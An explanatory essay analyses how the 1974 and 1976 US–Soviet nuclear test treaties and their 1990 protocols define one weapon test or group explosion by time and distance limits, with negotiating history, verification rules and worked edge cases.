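# Time and distance windows that define a single nuclear test or group explosion

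## Why yield limits needed a definition of one explosion

In two treaties in the mid-1970s, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap their underground nuclear explosions at 150 kilotons. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 (the threshold treaty) limits tests of nuclear weapons. The Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty of 1976 (the peaceful explosions treaty) limits nuclear blasts for engineering work, such as digging canals or hollowing out underground gas stores. The cap works only if both sides agree on what counts as one explosion, so the negotiators defined it by time and distance, in seconds and kilometres.

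### Yield and underground testing

The yield of a nuclear explosion is the energy it releases, expressed as the amount of TNT that would release the same energy. One kiloton (kt) equals a thousand tons of TNT, and one megaton (Mt) equals a million. Edward Ifft's *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty* puts the yield of the Hiroshima bomb at about 15 kt, so the 150 kt limit equals roughly ten Hiroshima bombs. The limit was low enough to constrain testing. Ifft, who was deputy head of the US delegation in 1974, counts at least 24 Soviet tests with reported yields above 150 kt between 1972 and 1976, including three between 1.5 and 10 Mt.

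By then both countries tested only underground. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 had banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but it allowed underground explosions as long as no radioactive debris crossed the testing country's border. For an underground explosion, a crew places the device in a canister at the bottom of a drilled shaft or inside a tunnel. The emplacement point is the device's location when it explodes. A crew can put several canisters in one hole or use several holes at once, so a single test can involve more than one device.

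### Two ways to measure a yield

An underground explosion sends out tremors that seismometers pick up thousands of kilometres away. Teleseismic measurement uses the strength of those tremors to estimate yield, so each side can monitor the other's tests from home. But converting tremor strength to yield is difficult because the result depends on the rock around the device, the water in that rock and the path the waves take. In *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007), Roland Timerbaev, who negotiated both treaties for the Soviet side, explains that equally strong explosions in granite and sedimentary rock give different seismic magnitudes. Explosions in the hard rock of the Semipalatinsk test site in Kazakhstan produced stronger signals than equal explosions in Nevada, which fed American suspicions that the Soviet Union was cheating. Ifft writes that for some Soviet tests, the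 same data could support an estimate above or below 150 kt.

Hydrodynamic measurement is done on site and works out the yield of a nuclear explosion from the speed of the shock wave very close to it. Inspectors run a cable down a hole near the device. The shock wave crushes the cable as it moves outward, and the rate at which the cable gets shorter gives the speed of the wave. This measures yield more accurately than estimating it from distant tremors, but it requires letting foreign personnel and their instruments onto the site. Before 1976 the Soviet Union had never accepted on-site observation under an arms control agreement.

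A cable beside a device measures that device's yield, but a distant seismometer measures only the total yield when several devices go off close together, as the US government acknowledged in its fact sheet *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1976).

### One limit in two treaties

The delegations wrote the threshold treaty in Moscow in the early summer of 1974, in about three weeks by Timerbaev's account and five by Ifft's. They left the yield limit blank. The Soviet weapons and defence ministries had first wanted a sliding scale, which Timerbaev remembers as allowing one or two explosions above a megaton, three or four of 500 kt, and so on downwards. The Soviet delegation saw that this scheme, which was more complicated than a single threshold, would need very strict monitoring that the Soviet government was not prepared to accept, and that a permitted megaton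 test would be hard to defend in public.

It is less certain how the leaders arrived at 150 kt. Timerbaev heard the story second-hand from William Hyland, a former White House official, and recorded it in his diary ten years after the event. In Hyland's version, the US military wanted 600 kt, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger thought that far too high, and he and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, settled on 200 kt. Kissinger then reconsidered, and President Richard Nixon proposed 150 kt at the summit. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, agreed over Gromyko's objection. Nixon and Brezhnev signed on 3 July 1974. Nothing in Hyland's account suggests that 150 kt marked a boundary in physics or weapon design.

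The negotiators still had to deal with engineering explosions. The Soviet Union wanted to keep its active programme, while the United States was losing interest in a similar one it had run. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Kissinger asked Gromyko whether a peaceful nuclear explosion is a weapons test and whether it violates the threshold. Nobody found a good way to answer the first question by examining the device, because a nuclear explosive for digging a canal uses the same technology as a warhead. Late one night in June, Ifft, a colleague and Timerbaev agreed to recommend a separate treaty. The two Americans went straight to the US ambassador, who approved the idea, and both governments accepted it.

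The second treaty took much longer to negotiate, from October 1974 to the spring of 1976. President Gerald Ford signed it in Washington and Brezhnev signed it in Moscow on 28 May 1976. It sets the same 150 kt limit for any individual explosion. According to the State Department's *Telegram 95986 From the Department of State to the Mission in Geneva*, the negotiators had looked for a way to allow larger peaceful explosions without giving either side a weapons benefit, but had found none. Fred Iklé, who directed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued in the White House's *Press Conference of Fred Ikle* (1976) that with equal limits, a state gains nothing by disguising a weapon test as engineering, because it may fire the same yield at its own test site.

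Location decides which treaty applies. Any underground nuclear explosion at a declared weapon test site counts as a weapon test, whatever its purpose, and falls under the threshold treaty. Any underground nuclear explosion elsewhere falls under the *Treaty on Underground Nuclear Explosions for Peaceful Purposes* (1976). The declared sites were Nevada for the United States, and Semipalatinsk and the Arctic archipelago of Novaya Zemlya for the Soviet Union. Ifft calls this a clever solution, since it avoids arguments about intent. Timerbaev calls the rule a formality and concedes that a state could still hide a weapon test inside a peaceful explosion. I think both are right, because the rule makes classification easy but relies on the equal yield limit and inspection to deal with disguised weapon tests.

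Neither treaty took legal effect for more than fourteen years. The two governments undertook to respect the limit from 31 March 1976, but the US Senate did not approve ratification, largely because of doubts about measurement. In the Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearings published as *Threshold Test Ban and Peaceful Nuclear Explosion Treaties* (1977), Philip Habib, then Under Secretary of State, conceded that the United States could not be certain whether a Soviet test at or near 150 kt had exceeded the limit. According to Timerbaev, the United States sent the Soviet Union 13 inquiries about possible breaches between 1976 and 1985, and received eight.

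Even the state firing a device could not predict its yield exactly, so the parties had agreed to treat one or two slight, unintended breaches a year as a matter for consultation, not a violation. In 1988 each side measured an explosion at the other's test site to try out the hydrodynamic method. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet part of the experiment, later said the Nevada shot had a yield of 180 kt. New protocols with on-site measurement followed in June 1990, and both treaties entered into force on 11 December that year.

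### The missing unit

Under a 150 kt limit, two 100 kt devices fired at the same instant in neighbouring shafts are lawful if they count as two explosions, but unlawful if they count as a single explosion of 200 kt. The limit is therefore ambiguous for such a test until the parties specify in writing how to count the devices.

A yield limit would not work if devices always counted separately or always counted together, regardless of timing. In the first case, a state could lawfully fire ten 100 kt devices at once and release a megaton. An observer abroad would measure a total of about a megaton and could not show whether any one device had far exceeded the limit. In the second case, a year of testing would count as one test, and a state that had fired one 100 kt device could never fire another. The parties had to set a cutoff between these extremes, even though any cutoff would treat some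 nearly identical pairs of explosions differently.

Limiting the yield of each device would serve the purpose of the treaties only if the other government could tell the devices apart. The 1976 fact sheet describes the central problem for the peaceful explosions treaty as making sure that no single device exceeds 150 kt. By that standard, a pair of 100 kt devices is harmless, because neither one is a test of a 200 kt weapon. But the other government has to be able to confirm that there were two devices of 100 kt and not one of 180 kt with a small companion.

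Article I of the *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1974) forbids "any underground nuclear weapon test having a yield exceeding 150 kilotons", but the treaty does not define a test. Neither does the original *Protocol to the Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*, which Nixon and Brezhnev signed the same day. The protocol's five paragraphs deal with the exchange of data on test sites and past tests, the timing of that exchange, new sites, the duty to test only in declared areas, and the location rule, but they do not cover devices fired together.

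The protocol comes closest to defining a test in its last paragraph, which counts "all underground nuclear explosions" at the test sites as nuclear weapon tests. Even if this means that each explosion is a separate test, the protocol does not define an explosion either, so people could disagree about how many explosions occur when two devices go off together in neighbouring shafts.

The same article also requires each party to keep the number of its tests "to a minimum", which creates the opposite incentive for counting them. Without a definition, a state that fires two devices together could try to count them as two tests under the yield limit and as one test under this requirement.

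The peaceful explosions treaty of 1976 closed this gap for explosions away from the test sites. It defined a "group explosion" as two or more explosions, each no more than five seconds after the last, at points that can be linked in steps of no more than 40 kilometres. A group may total more than 150 kt, up to 1.5 Mt, if the other side can identify and measure each explosion in it. Weapon tests had no such definition until the protocol of 1990, which counts explosions as one test if they fall within a circle two kilometres across and a total period of 0.1 second. So throughout the period when the two states observed the weapon-test limit without having ratified it, neither the treaty nor its protocol defined what the limit applied to.

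Because the two definitions differ so much, the location of explosions now determines whether they are counted together, as well as which treaty applies. Two 100 kt explosions one second and five kilometres apart are two separate tests at a weapon test site, but one group of 200 kt anywhere else.

### Gap limits and span limits

The 1976 and 1990 definitions set different numerical limits and apply them to different distances. The 1976 definition limits the distance from one explosion to the next, while the 1990 definition limits the distance across the whole set.

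A restaurant could use either of two rules to decide which guests belong to one party. Under a gap limit, a guest belongs if he or she arrives within ten minutes of the previous guest. Four guests who arrive at 7:00, 7:08, 7:16 and 7:24 then form one party, although the last arrives 24 minutes after the first. A fifth guest at 7:32 would also belong, because the rule does not limit the total time. Under a span limit, everyone in a party must arrive within the same ten minutes, so the four guests cannot be a single party.

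Distance works the same way. A queue can stretch down the street even if each person stands within a metre of the next, but people who must all fit inside a bus shelter cannot be further apart than the length of the shelter.

Under a gap limit, one extra arrival in the middle can join two parties into one, and the party can keep growing for as long as people keep coming. A span limit limits how long this can go on, but it can leave unclear who belongs to which party. If guests arrive at 7:00, 7:08 and 7:16, a ten-minute span could group the 7:08 guests with either of the others, so the restaurant has to decide when the ten minutes begin.

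A similar question now arises for artificial intelligence, where some rules impose duties based on how much computation a developer uses to train a model. A developer can train a model in several stages, with pauses between them and in more than one place, so these rules also need to define which stages count toward one total.

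## Group explosions under the 1976 treaty

Article II(c) of the *Treaty on Underground Nuclear Explosions for Peaceful Purposes* treats several explosions as one group if they occur close together in both time and location. This definition matters to a state planning a row of charges because the treaty limits a group's aggregate yield and lets the other side send observers with instruments if that yield exceeds 150 kt. The definition does not depend on who fires the explosives or whether they serve the same project.

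### Time and place

The time condition is that the interval between successive explosions "does not exceed five seconds". To verify this, an inspector would list the explosions in firing order and check each interval, because the count restarts with every explosion.

To check the place condition, the inspector would mark each emplacement point on a map and draw a straight line between every two points no more than 40 km apart. The explosions meet the condition if the lines connect all the points into one network, whatever its shape. Two explosives 70 km apart would fail on their own, but would meet the condition if a third were within 40 km of both.

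Both conditions limit the gaps between explosions, so neither sets a fixed limit on the group's total duration or length. A group of *n* explosions can last up to 5 × (*n* − 1) seconds and stretch up to 40 × (*n* − 1) km. Twenty charges, for example, can be fired over 95 seconds and placed along a straight line 760 km long.

The firing order does not have to follow the row. A crew could set off the charge at the western end first, the one at the eastern end four seconds later, and then work inwards from both sides. Successive explosions would be hundreds of kilometres apart, but the charges between them would still link them on the map, so all twenty would count as one group.

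A set of explosions must meet both the time and distance conditions to count as a group explosion. Two charges a kilometre apart are separate explosions if they go off ten seconds apart. Two charges 50 km apart with no other charge between them are also separate, even if they go off at the same instant.

### Hard cases

If the crew fires the twenty charges at five-second intervals but waits six seconds between the tenth and the eleventh, the row becomes two groups of ten, each lasting 45 seconds. No group can include charges from both halves, because those charges are at least six seconds apart. If each charge yields 100 kt, the longer pause keeps the explosions within the treaty's 1,500 kt limit for a group, because they form two groups of 1,000 kt instead of one of 2,000 kt.

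A distant explosion cannot link two others into a group, even if its timing fits. If two charges 10 km apart go off eight seconds apart, and a third explodes 1,000 km away midway through that interval, the gaps between successive explosions are only four seconds. But the third explosion fails the distance condition, and without it the eight-second gap is too long, so all three count as individual explosions. If the third explosion were 30 km from one of the others, all three would be a group, even if a different ministry had fired it for a different purpose.

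The reverse case depends on the word "successive". If the same two charges are fired four seconds apart and the distant explosion again occurs halfway through the interval, a lawyer could argue that the two charges are no longer successive. On that reading, a state could break up any group by firing a small shot elsewhere in the country between the charges. The sensible reading is that "successive" refers only to the order of explosions within the set under examination.

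An inspector would first split the list of explosions at every pause longer than five seconds, then split each part wherever there is a gap of more than 40 km between explosions. Separating distant explosions can leave new pauses longer than five seconds, so the inspector would repeat both steps until nothing changed. The list would exclude weapon tests, which fall under the other treaty.

A group can contain smaller groups. If three 60 kt charges lie 10 km apart and go off at three-second intervals, they form a group of 180 kt, and the first two also form a group of 120 kt. Article II(c) does not require a group to include every explosion that qualifies, but Article III applies its limits to "any group explosion", and the three charges are one however the state declares them. The state therefore cannot stay below the 150 kt level at which observers have a right to attend by declaring the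 first two charges as a group and the third as an individual explosion. Adding a charge can only raise the total, so if the largest group stays within an aggregate limit, every smaller group inside it does too, and the other side needs to check only the largest.

Every explosion either stands alone or belongs to exactly one largest group. If two groups share an explosion, their lines on the map meet there and form one network. Each group is also an unbroken chain of short time intervals, and both chains pass through the shared explosion, so the two groups are parts of a bigger one. Span limits do not have this property, which is why the restaurant guest at 7:08 could belong to either of two parties.

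### What a group may release

Ten explosions at the maximum of 150 kt each would reach the group limit of 1,500 kt. The twenty charges in the long row could average up to 75 kt each.

The treaty requires each explosion in a group to be identifiable and measurable only when the aggregate yield exceeds 150 kt, which is also the limit for a single explosion. If five explosions total 140 kt, the other side can tell from the total alone that none exceeded the limit. A total of 180 kt could come from three lawful explosions of 60 kt, or from an unlawful one of 160 kt and two of 10 kt, so the other side needs the individual yields to tell which occurred.

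The 1,500 kt limit was too low for the biggest engineering schemes. The largest salvos in an American plan to dig a sea-level canal across Central America would have released between 7.5 and 13 Mt, depending on the route, according to a Lawrence Livermore Laboratory memorandum that the Senate Foreign Relations Committee printed in its 1977 hearings. Even so, Robert Fri, then acting head of the US Energy Research and Development Administration, told the committee that the limits would accommodate most peaceful explosions.

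George Rathjens, who chaired the Federation of American Scientists, found it hard to think of any use for the group provision except excavation, which would probably break the 1963 treaty by spreading radioactive debris abroad. In a written answer to the committee, the Department of Energy cited two other uses that Soviet officials had described, releasing natural gas from rock and mining deep ore. Both could take place deep enough to keep the debris underground.

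### What the other side could check

Under the original 1976 protocol to the *Treaty on Underground Nuclear Explosions for Peaceful Purposes*, verification requirements rose with the planned aggregate yield of the group. A state firing a group of up to 100 kt only had to supply data. Between 100 and 150 kt, observers would attend if both sides thought it appropriate. Above 150 kt, observers had the right to attend and measure the yield of every explosion. Above 500 kt, they could also set up a network of seismometers around the site.

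The seismometers were meant to detect any explosion that the host had not declared. According to the U.S. State Department's *Telegram 95986 From the Department of State*, which contains the American briefing paper on the finished treaty, the negotiators made the checks stricter where cheating would be easier, and a secret explosion would be easier to hide in a group of 500 to 1,500 kt than in a smaller one. Mahlon Gates, who ran the Nevada Operations Office, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that his teams would put instruments in each emplacement hole. The Department of Energy later estimated that a visit to a group in the top range would take 23 people and cost about $1.76 million.

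The 1976 protocol also required data precise enough to apply Article II(c). For an aggregate yield above 50 kt, the state had to declare the relative position of each explosive to within 100 metres and the planned intervals to a tenth of a second, at least 60 days before it began placing the explosives. Within 90 days after a group explosion of that size, it had to report the actual intervals to a millisecond. The reported intervals would therefore distinguish a pause of 4.9 seconds from one of 5.1 seconds, but they came from the state that had fired the group.

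In 1990 the two governments replaced this protocol with a stricter one that kept the same definition of a group. The new protocol to the *Treaty on Underground Nuclear Explosions for Peaceful Purposes* bans any group above 150 kt unless both sides first agree on specific procedures for identifying and measuring each explosion, so either side can block the other's large group by not agreeing to the procedures. Under the 1976 rules, a state could go ahead if it gave the required notice and admitted the observers. The new protocol also lowers the yields at which on-site checks begin.

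| Planned aggregate yield | 1976 protocol | 1990 protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 35 kt | Data only | No right to on-site checks |
| Over 35 to 50 kt | Data only | Right to an on-site inspection |
| Over 50 to 100 kt | Data only | Right to hydrodynamic measurement of each explosion, or to an inspection instead |
| Over 100 to 150 kt | Observers if both sides think it appropriate | As for 50 to 100 kt |
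| Over 150 to 500 kt | Right to send observers and measure each explosion | Banned without agreed procedures; right to hydrodynamic measurement and a local seismic network |
| Over 500 to 1,500 kt | The same, plus a local seismic network | As for 150 to 500 kt |

### The rule about five small charges

Under a strange provision of the 1976 protocol, a group with a planned aggregate yield above 500 kt may not contain "more than five individual explosions, each of which has" a yield of 50 kt or less.

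This rule must mean that a group with a total yield above 500 kt may include no more than five explosions of 50 kt or less, with no limit on the number of larger explosions. If the rule instead limited the whole group to five explosions of at most 50 kt each, the total could not exceed 250 kt, so no group above 500 kt could comply.

This reading makes the provision workable but produces odd results. Twenty charges of 50 kt each, totalling 1,000 kt, would break the rule because all twenty are small. Twenty charges of 51 kt would comply, although they release more energy. Ten charges of 50 kt would also comply, since their total of exactly 500 kt does not exceed the threshold.

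The rule also gives large groups a maximum size, which Article II(c) does not. The 1,500 kt limit allows at most 29 charges of more than 50 kt each. With five small charges added, the group has 34 explosions and 33 gaps, so it can last no more than 165 seconds and stretch no further than 1,320 km. A group of 500 kt or less has no such maximum, because a state could keep adding smaller and smaller charges.

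The American briefing paper gives no reason for the rule. It may have been a safeguard for the local seismic network, because observers looking for an undeclared explosion first have to account for all the declared ones, and small explosions are the easiest to miss among large ones. The 1990 protocol's section on the depth and composition of explosions no longer includes the rule. By then, no group explosion above 150 kt could take place without agreement, so the other side could object to an awkward mixture of charges case by case.

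### How the limit came to be 1,500 kilotons

The Soviet delegation opened the talks in October 1974 by opposing any limit on the yield or number of peaceful explosions. But according to the U.S. State Department's *Telegram 16952 From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*, Soviet negotiators said that groups of less than 1,000 kt would be enough for most excavation for projects such as canals, which was their main reason for wanting large groups. They did not formally commit to that figure.

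The second round ran from 10 February to 22 March 1975. The U.S. State Department's *Telegram 77350 From the Department of State* records that the United States proposed a limit of 500 kt for an excavation salvo, while the Soviet Union still wanted no limit. The Soviet side also proposed a limit of 150 kt for a single contained explosion, one deep enough to keep its debris underground, and a higher total for a group of them if the layout allowed the other side to distinguish and measure each explosion. The Americans agreed to consider this. Article III sets almost the same condition for groups above 150 kt, but applies it to excavation as well.

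In May 1975 the United States privately proposed limits of 150 kt for each individual peaceful explosion and one megaton for a group. The Soviet Union accepted the general approach that summer but asked for a few larger excavation shots and a group limit of two megatons. In *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff*, Lodal and Sonnenfeldt told Kissinger that the American side was worried about the higher figure because, as the total rose above one megaton, there was some risk that the ground shock of the whole group could mask a single explosion over 150 kt.

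The United States kept its earlier yield figure for the round that began in September. In *National Security Decision Memorandum 304*, Kissinger (1975) told the delegation to state a preference for 150 kt per explosion and to accept one megaton for any salvo. The delegation was also to ask for observers and on-site yield measurement at every group explosion above 150 kt.

The final limit of 1.5 Mt is exactly halfway between the two proposals. None of these documents describes the bargain, but the negotiators probably split the difference. In 1977 Sayre Stevens, a deputy director of the Central Intelligence Agency, gave the Senate Foreign Relations Committee the official explanation, which was that the limit was meant to prevent a state from hiding the signal of a weapon test in a salvo. This is a good reason for having a limit, but it does not explain the choice of 1.5 Mt. American officials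 had thought that the risk began at about 1 Mt, but they accepted a limit 50 percent higher.

The American draft treaty of September 1975, as Lodal and Sonnenfeldt describe it, provided for seismic instruments at every group explosion above 150 kt, but the 1976 protocol allowed a local seismic network only above 500 kt. The United States obtained the 150 kt threshold in 1990.

### Why five seconds and 40 kilometres

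According to the U.S. State Department briefing paper, the treaty has a category for group explosions because they are so close in distance and time that teleseismic measurement cannot reliably tell them apart and measure each one. The treaty therefore treats them together and, above 150 kt, provides for instruments that can work at close range.

That reason does not explain the choice of five seconds and 40 km. Neither figure appears in the American records of the first two rounds or in the instructions for September 1975. By March 1975 the Soviet Union had offered to declare the relative positions of the explosives "in space and time" for groups above 150 kt, but the U.S. State Department summary gives no figure for how close they had to be.

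In the published testimony from the 1977 Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearings, nobody explains why the negotiators chose five seconds or 40 km. Government witnesses appeared on 28 July, 3 August and 8 September and discussed the yield limits, the observers and the instruments at length. The senators asked several times why the yield limit was 150 kt, but they did not ask about the five seconds or the 40 km. The published text of the CIA session on 3 August has many deletions for security reasons, so an explanation could have been removed.

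The stated reason does at least explain the choice of gap limits. A seismologist could easily separate the first and last charges in a row 760 km long if they were the only two. But there are eighteen more in between, and if the tremors from each explosion run into those from the next, the recording can't be divided cleanly, however long the row is.

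## A single weapon test under the 1990 protocol

American and Soviet negotiators rewrote the rules for checking weapon tests between November 1987 and May 1990, defining a single test much more narrowly than a group explosion. Section I of the new protocol to the *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* defines a test as either one underground nuclear explosion at a test site or several that occur "within an area delineated by a circle having a diameter of two kilometers", with no more than 0.1 second between the first and the last. The protocol adds together the yields of all the explosions in a test, and the total may not exceed 150 kt.

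Charles Archambeau, a seismologist at the University of Colorado, argued in a statement printed in the *Congressional Record* (1990) that this makes weapon tests easier to check than peaceful group explosions. The other side only has to confirm that a weapon test's total yield is within 150 kt, but it has to check each explosion in a large peaceful group.

### Explosions and canisters

The protocol defines an explosion as "the release of nuclear energy from an explosive canister" and a canister as "the container or covering for one or more nuclear explosives". Three devices fired in one canister therefore count as one explosion. If they are in three separate canisters, they count as three explosions, which still form one test if they fall within the protocol's circle and 0.1-second window.

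The yield limit is the same however many canisters a test uses. Three 60 kt devices fired together release 180 kt and break the limit whether or not they share a canister. But the number of canisters does affect what the verifying party, the state entitled to check the test, can measure. If the test's planned yield exceeds 50 kt, the verifying party may use the hydrodynamic method on each explosion. This measures the yield of each canister, but the verifying party has no right to a yield for each device.

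The definition of an explosion has no time limit, so in principle a canister could hold two devices set to fire a second apart, but the first would destroy the second almost at once. In the protocol's standard layouts, a canister is at most 12 metres long.

If the verifying party gives notice that it will use the hydrodynamic method, neighbouring canisters in the same test must be at least 50 metres apart, unless the two governments agree otherwise. The testing state must also time the explosions so that observers can follow each shock wave along at least 30 metres of the hole that holds their sensors.

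The 1990 protocol keeps the old rule that every underground nuclear explosion at a test site counts as a weapon test, but the rule is no longer needed to determine the number of tests.

Two explosions inside the circle and within the 0.1 second should be counted as one test, even though the definition also says a test can be "a single underground nuclear explosion". If each explosion could be counted as a separate test under that phrase, nobody would ever have to add yields together, and the second half of the definition would have no effect.

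### Fitting explosions into the circle

The protocol gives no worked examples, so the way its limits apply to awkward cases is a matter of deduction from the wording.

The limits of two kilometres and 0.1 second apply to the whole set of explosions, however many there are. Twenty explosions in one weapon test must therefore fit within the same limits as two, whereas a peaceful group of twenty can extend over 760 km and 95 seconds. Twenty explosions fired five milliseconds apart would take 95 milliseconds, within the 100-millisecond limit. Twenty-two at the same interval would take 105 milliseconds and would not qualify as a single test.

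The protocol does not tie the circle's centre to any shaft or landmark, so an inspector can place the circle anywhere on the map. Depth seems not to matter, because the circle defines an area, and two canisters at different depths in one vertical shaft occupy the same point on the map.

Two explosions fit in the circle if they are no more than two kilometres apart. Three explosions may not fit even if each pair does. For example, if three shafts form a triangle with sides of two kilometres, a circle that holds two of them has those two at opposite ends of its diameter. The third shaft is then about 1.73 km from the centre, outside the circle's one-kilometre radius. The smallest circle that can hold all three has a diameter of 4/√3 km, or about 2.31 km.

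If a crew fires a 60 kt explosion in each shaft at the same instant, the three cannot count as one 180 kt test. Any two can count as a 120 kt test and the third as a separate 60 kt test, both within the limit. But if the shafts are a few hundred metres closer together, at 1.73 km apart, all three fit in the circle and count as a single 180 kt test, which is unlawful.

For a larger set, the inspector could draw a disc of one-kilometre radius around each emplacement point. If all the discs overlap somewhere, a circle two kilometres in diameter centred on that spot will contain every point. By Helly's theorem, all the discs share a point if every three of them do, so the inspector only needs to check the explosions in threes. The points always fit if no two are more than √3 km (about 1.73 km) apart.

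### Explosions that could belong to more than one test

The time limit can also make it unclear which explosions form a single test. Suppose that three explosions in the same circle go off at 0, 0.08 and 0.16 seconds. The first and second are close enough in time to form one test, and so are the second and third, but all three together take too long to count as one. The protocol does not specify which pair belongs together. The gap limits for peaceful explosions avoid this problem.

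The choice of which explosions to pair can determine whether the state has broken the limit. If the yields are 100, 40 and 120 kt in firing order, pairing the first two gives lawful tests of 140 and 120 kt, while pairing the last two gives a lawful test of 100 kt and an unlawful one of 160 kt.

One possible rule would start a 0.1-second window at the first explosion, end the test when the window closes, and start a new window at the next explosion. This rule is simple, but it would let a state split a test by firing a small charge first. Two 100 kt explosions at 0.06 and 0.14 seconds are 0.08 seconds apart and form one unlawful test of 200 kt. If the state adds a 1 kt charge at time zero, the first test ends at 0.1 second with a yield of 101 kt, and the last explosion becomes a separate test of 100 kt.

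A stricter reading seems better. The treaty forbids "any" test above 150 kt, so an inspector can treat every set of explosions that meets the definition as a test. The inspector would take each explosion in turn and list it with every explosion in the next 0.1 second. If any explosions on the list fit in one circle and total more than 150 kt, the state has broken the limit. The tiny charge then makes no difference, because the two 100 kt explosions still meet the definition as a pair.

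This settles the yield limit but not the number of tests, because one explosion can belong to two overlapping pairs. Four explosions of 30 kt each, fired in the same circle at intervals of 0.06 seconds, could be counted as two tests of 60 kt, or as three tests of 30, 60 and 30 kt if the middle two are paired. The right to hydrodynamic measurement normally begins above 50 kt, so the verifying party could measure all four explosions under the first count but only the middle two under the second.

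The protocol's notification and measurement rules also depend on the number of tests. Every June, each state must tell the other how many tests above 35 kt and above 50 kt it expects to conduct in the next calendar year. For the first five years, if a state conducts fewer than two tests above 50 kt in a year, the other side may measure two of that state's largest tests by the hydrodynamic method. After that, the minimum falls to one test a year.

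The times that a state reports would not help much when explosions are about 0.1 second apart. After a test, the state must give the other side the actual time to the nearest 0.1 second, which is as long as the period allowed for a single test. If it reports two tests 0.1 second apart, the real interval could be anything from almost zero to almost 0.2 seconds. It also reports one time per test, so it must first decide how many tests there were. For large peaceful groups, the 1976 rules required intervals to the millisecond. An inspector of weapon tests would need more precise timing from instruments than the reported times provide.

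The two governments could have taken such a dispute to the Bilateral Consultative Commission, a joint body that the protocol set up. The commission can agree on technical changes without new ratification. But Ronald Lehman, who directed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, assured senators in a letter that any change to the parties' substantive rights and obligations would require a formal amendment. A new time limit or a bigger circle would probably require one, because it would change what the 150 kt limit applies to.

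### The two-second rule

Section III(5) of the 1990 protocol applies to separate tests that each have a planned yield above 35 kt. A state may fire two such tests less than two seconds apart only if both governments agree on how to verify them.

At a test site, two 100 kt explosions one kilometre apart can fall under three different rules, depending on the interval between them. Elsewhere, the limit on that interval is five seconds, so three intervals that fall under different rules at a test site can all give the same result.

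| Interval | At a weapon test site | Away from the test sites |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 seconds | One test of 200 kt, banned | One group of 200 kt, banned without agreed procedures |
| 0.5 seconds | Two tests of 100 kt, allowed only with agreement on verification | One group of 200 kt, banned without agreed procedures |
| 3 seconds | Two tests of 100 kt, free of the two-second rule | One group of 200 kt, banned without agreed procedures |

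At a weapon test site, the 200 kt test breaks the treaty's central limit, so no agreement between the two governments' verification teams can make it lawful. If the explosions are half a second apart, their yields are lawful and verification is the only obstacle. An interval of exactly two seconds falls outside the rule, which covers only shorter intervals.

The two-second rule has no distance limit. If the two explosions were three kilometres apart, they would be separate tests even if fired at the same instant, and the state would need agreement to fire them. The same would apply if one were at Semipalatinsk and the other on Novaya Zemlya, more than 2,000 km away. Read literally, the rule also covers tests by different countries, because it refers to "any other test" above 35 kt. A Soviet test within two seconds of an American one would then need agreement. Each government would at least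 know of the risk, because it would receive the planned time of the other's test, to the nearest second, 48 hours or more in advance.

This rule also reduces the problems that overlapping cases can cause. In the example with the tiny first charge, a state claiming two tests of 101 and 100 kt would need the other government's agreement to fire them so close together. The other government could refuse or insist on a different count of tests.

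The two-second rule does not cover every case, because it applies only when both tests exceed 35 kt. The four 30 kt explosions need agreement if they form two tests of 60 kt, but not if they form tests of 30, 60 and 30 kt. It can also be unclear whether explosions comply with the 150 kt yield limit. Suppose explosions of 10, 120 and 34 kt occur in one circle at 0, 0.08 and 0.16 seconds. If the first two form a test of 130 kt, the remaining test is only 34 kt, so the two-second rule does not apply and both tests are lawful. If the last two form a test, its yield is 154 kt, which exceeds the limit.

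A state can conduct smaller tests as close together in time as it likes. For example, five 34 kt explosions fired in one circle at 0.2-second intervals count as five separate tests, even though they release 170 kt in 0.8 seconds. The state needs no agreement to conduct them, but the same five explosions within 0.1 second would count as one banned test.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence identified this weakness before ratification in *U.S. Capability to Monitor Soviet Compliance with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty* (1990), warning that the Soviet Union could make seismic yield estimates less reliable by firing several tests below 35 kt together. The committee thought this would work better for hiding a test above 35 or 50 kt, where the main rights to on-site checks begin, than for significantly exceeding 150 kt. David Boren, the committee's chairman, told the Senate that even a test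 at twice those levels would be well below 150 kt. By his reasoning, a state could avoid inspectors this way but would gain little towards testing a much larger weapon.

### Fifteen minutes around a reference test

Section III(5) sets a much longer separation around a reference test, a test that helps the verifying party measure another one with an unusual layout. The hydrodynamic method depends heavily on the arrangement of the device and the rock around it. A shaft more than four metres wide, for example, makes the layout non-standard, and on-site readings may be harder to interpret.

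For an unusual test with a planned yield above 50 kt, the verifying party can require a reference test in a standard layout by giving notice that it intends to use the hydrodynamic method. It measures the yield of the reference test on site and records both tests with its own distant seismometers, so it can compare the tremors from the unusual test with those from an explosion of known yield. An earlier test can serve as the reference if it meets the requirements. Otherwise, the testing state must conduct a reference test within 12 months of the unusual test.

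No other test, whatever its yield or site, may take place in the 15 minutes before or after a reference test unless the two governments agree otherwise. The protocol gives no reason for the 15 minutes, but the purpose is probably to keep the tremors of other explosions out of recordings that the verifying party will use for comparison.

A state that plans two tests on the same morning has to allow for delays. Under certain conditions, the protocol lets it fire a test up to 60 minutes late without further notice. A reference test planned for 10:00 could be delayed until 10:50, which is too close to another test planned for 11:00. The state would then have to move one of them or get the other side's agreement.

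### The reason for 0.1 second and two kilometres

During the ratification debate on 25 September 1990, Senator Richard Lugar said the negotiators had conservatively set the threshold for the hydrodynamic right at 50 kt so that the United States could directly measure any test that might exceed 150 kt or might appear from a distance to do so. Neither Lugar nor Boren gave a reason for the figures of 0.1 second or two kilometres in his speech.

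The public report of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence gives no reason for these figures either, including the 0.1-second period for a single test. It does list limits on closely spaced tests among the provisions "specifically designed to thwart evasion", which explains the purpose of a timing rule.

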